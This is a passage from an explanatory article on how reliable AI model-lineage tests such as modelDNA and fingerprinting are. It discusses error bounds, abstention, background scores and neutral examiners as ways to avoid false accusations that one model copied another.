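So an error-free result on 107 pairs is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.8%. If the true rate were 1%, the tool would still have a 34% chance of making no mistakes on those pairs.

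The 107 pairs are not independent, because the same 13 suspects and 8 candidate parents recur. If a false match depended mostly on something odd about the suspect, the benchmark would be closer to 13 trials than 107, and the upper bound would be about 21%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how little one can infer from the number of pairs alone.

Small error rates matter when a tool makes many comparisons. A *modelDNA* scan can compare a suspect with 37 base models. At an error rate of 0.1% per pair, 107 pairs would probably produce no errors, but up to 3.7% of scans could produce a false match. Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million models, so the number of possible comparisons is much larger.

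The scores are more reassuring than the error count. The highest probability of derivation for an unrelated pair was 0.66, below the 0.90 needed for a positive verdict, and the lowest for a real derivative was 0.94. Bin Adil and Aamir interpret the result as "no errors at this scale". They also warn that the ranking of the scores is more trustworthy than their exact values, because they fitted the probabilities to synthetic models.

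### What would reduce the risk?

Separate verdicts for each relationship would help most with the problem in the invented example. If the examiner sorted the 135 flagged models imperfectly, labeling 45 of the real copies, 8 of the output-trained models and 2 of the unrelated models as copies, then 45 of the 55 accusations of copying would be correct. That is 82% instead of 36%, and the test would still find 90% of the copies. This gain requires evidence that distinguishes the relationships. Similar answers, like those from Palmyra and Qwen, can't support a verdict of copied weights, however many categories the report offers.

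Abstention protects innocent developers but misses some real cases. Rawat and colleagues require two sets of prompts to agree. This rule produced no false detections among the seven public students when R1 was missing from the candidates. But it also withheld a verdict on s1.1-32B, a documented student of R1, because one set of prompts gave a weak result, even though the other gave a p-value of about 10<sup>-33</sup>.

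The wording of an abstention also affects the risk of a false claim. Bin Adil and Aamir say that none of their benchmark pairs fell in the range where *modelDNA* returns "same family but unresolved", but the unrelated pair with a probability of 0.66 did. Taken alone, that pair would get a verdict implying that two models from different families are related. A label such as "inconclusive" would be safer.

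Published background scores let readers judge whether a number is unusual, as the 0.3 to 0.7 range did for Pangu. They are most useful when they cover the innocent explanations for a match. For a claim of copied weights, they should include models from the same series, models trained on similar data and students of the same teacher. Chen and colleagues do part of this by reporting separate scores for independent models, models from one series and models with a shared base. On their own measure, pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models averaged 0.479, which is between the averages for independent models and for models from one series.

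A neutral party could choose the prompts, the comparison models and the threshold, which would remove most of a dishonest accuser's opportunities to manipulate the test. With fingerprints, the owner would only have to register the protected model in advance, and the neutral party could prepare the evidence if a dispute arose. This would be slower and more expensive than letting owners run their own tests, but serious disputes should be rare enough to justify the extra time and expense.

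A neutral examiner can still make honest errors. If the examiner ran the test from the invented example, it would still flag 80 models trained on outputs. If the owner had accused their developers of copying weights, all 80 claims would be false. The examiner therefore has to know which relationship the owner is alleging before choosing a test.
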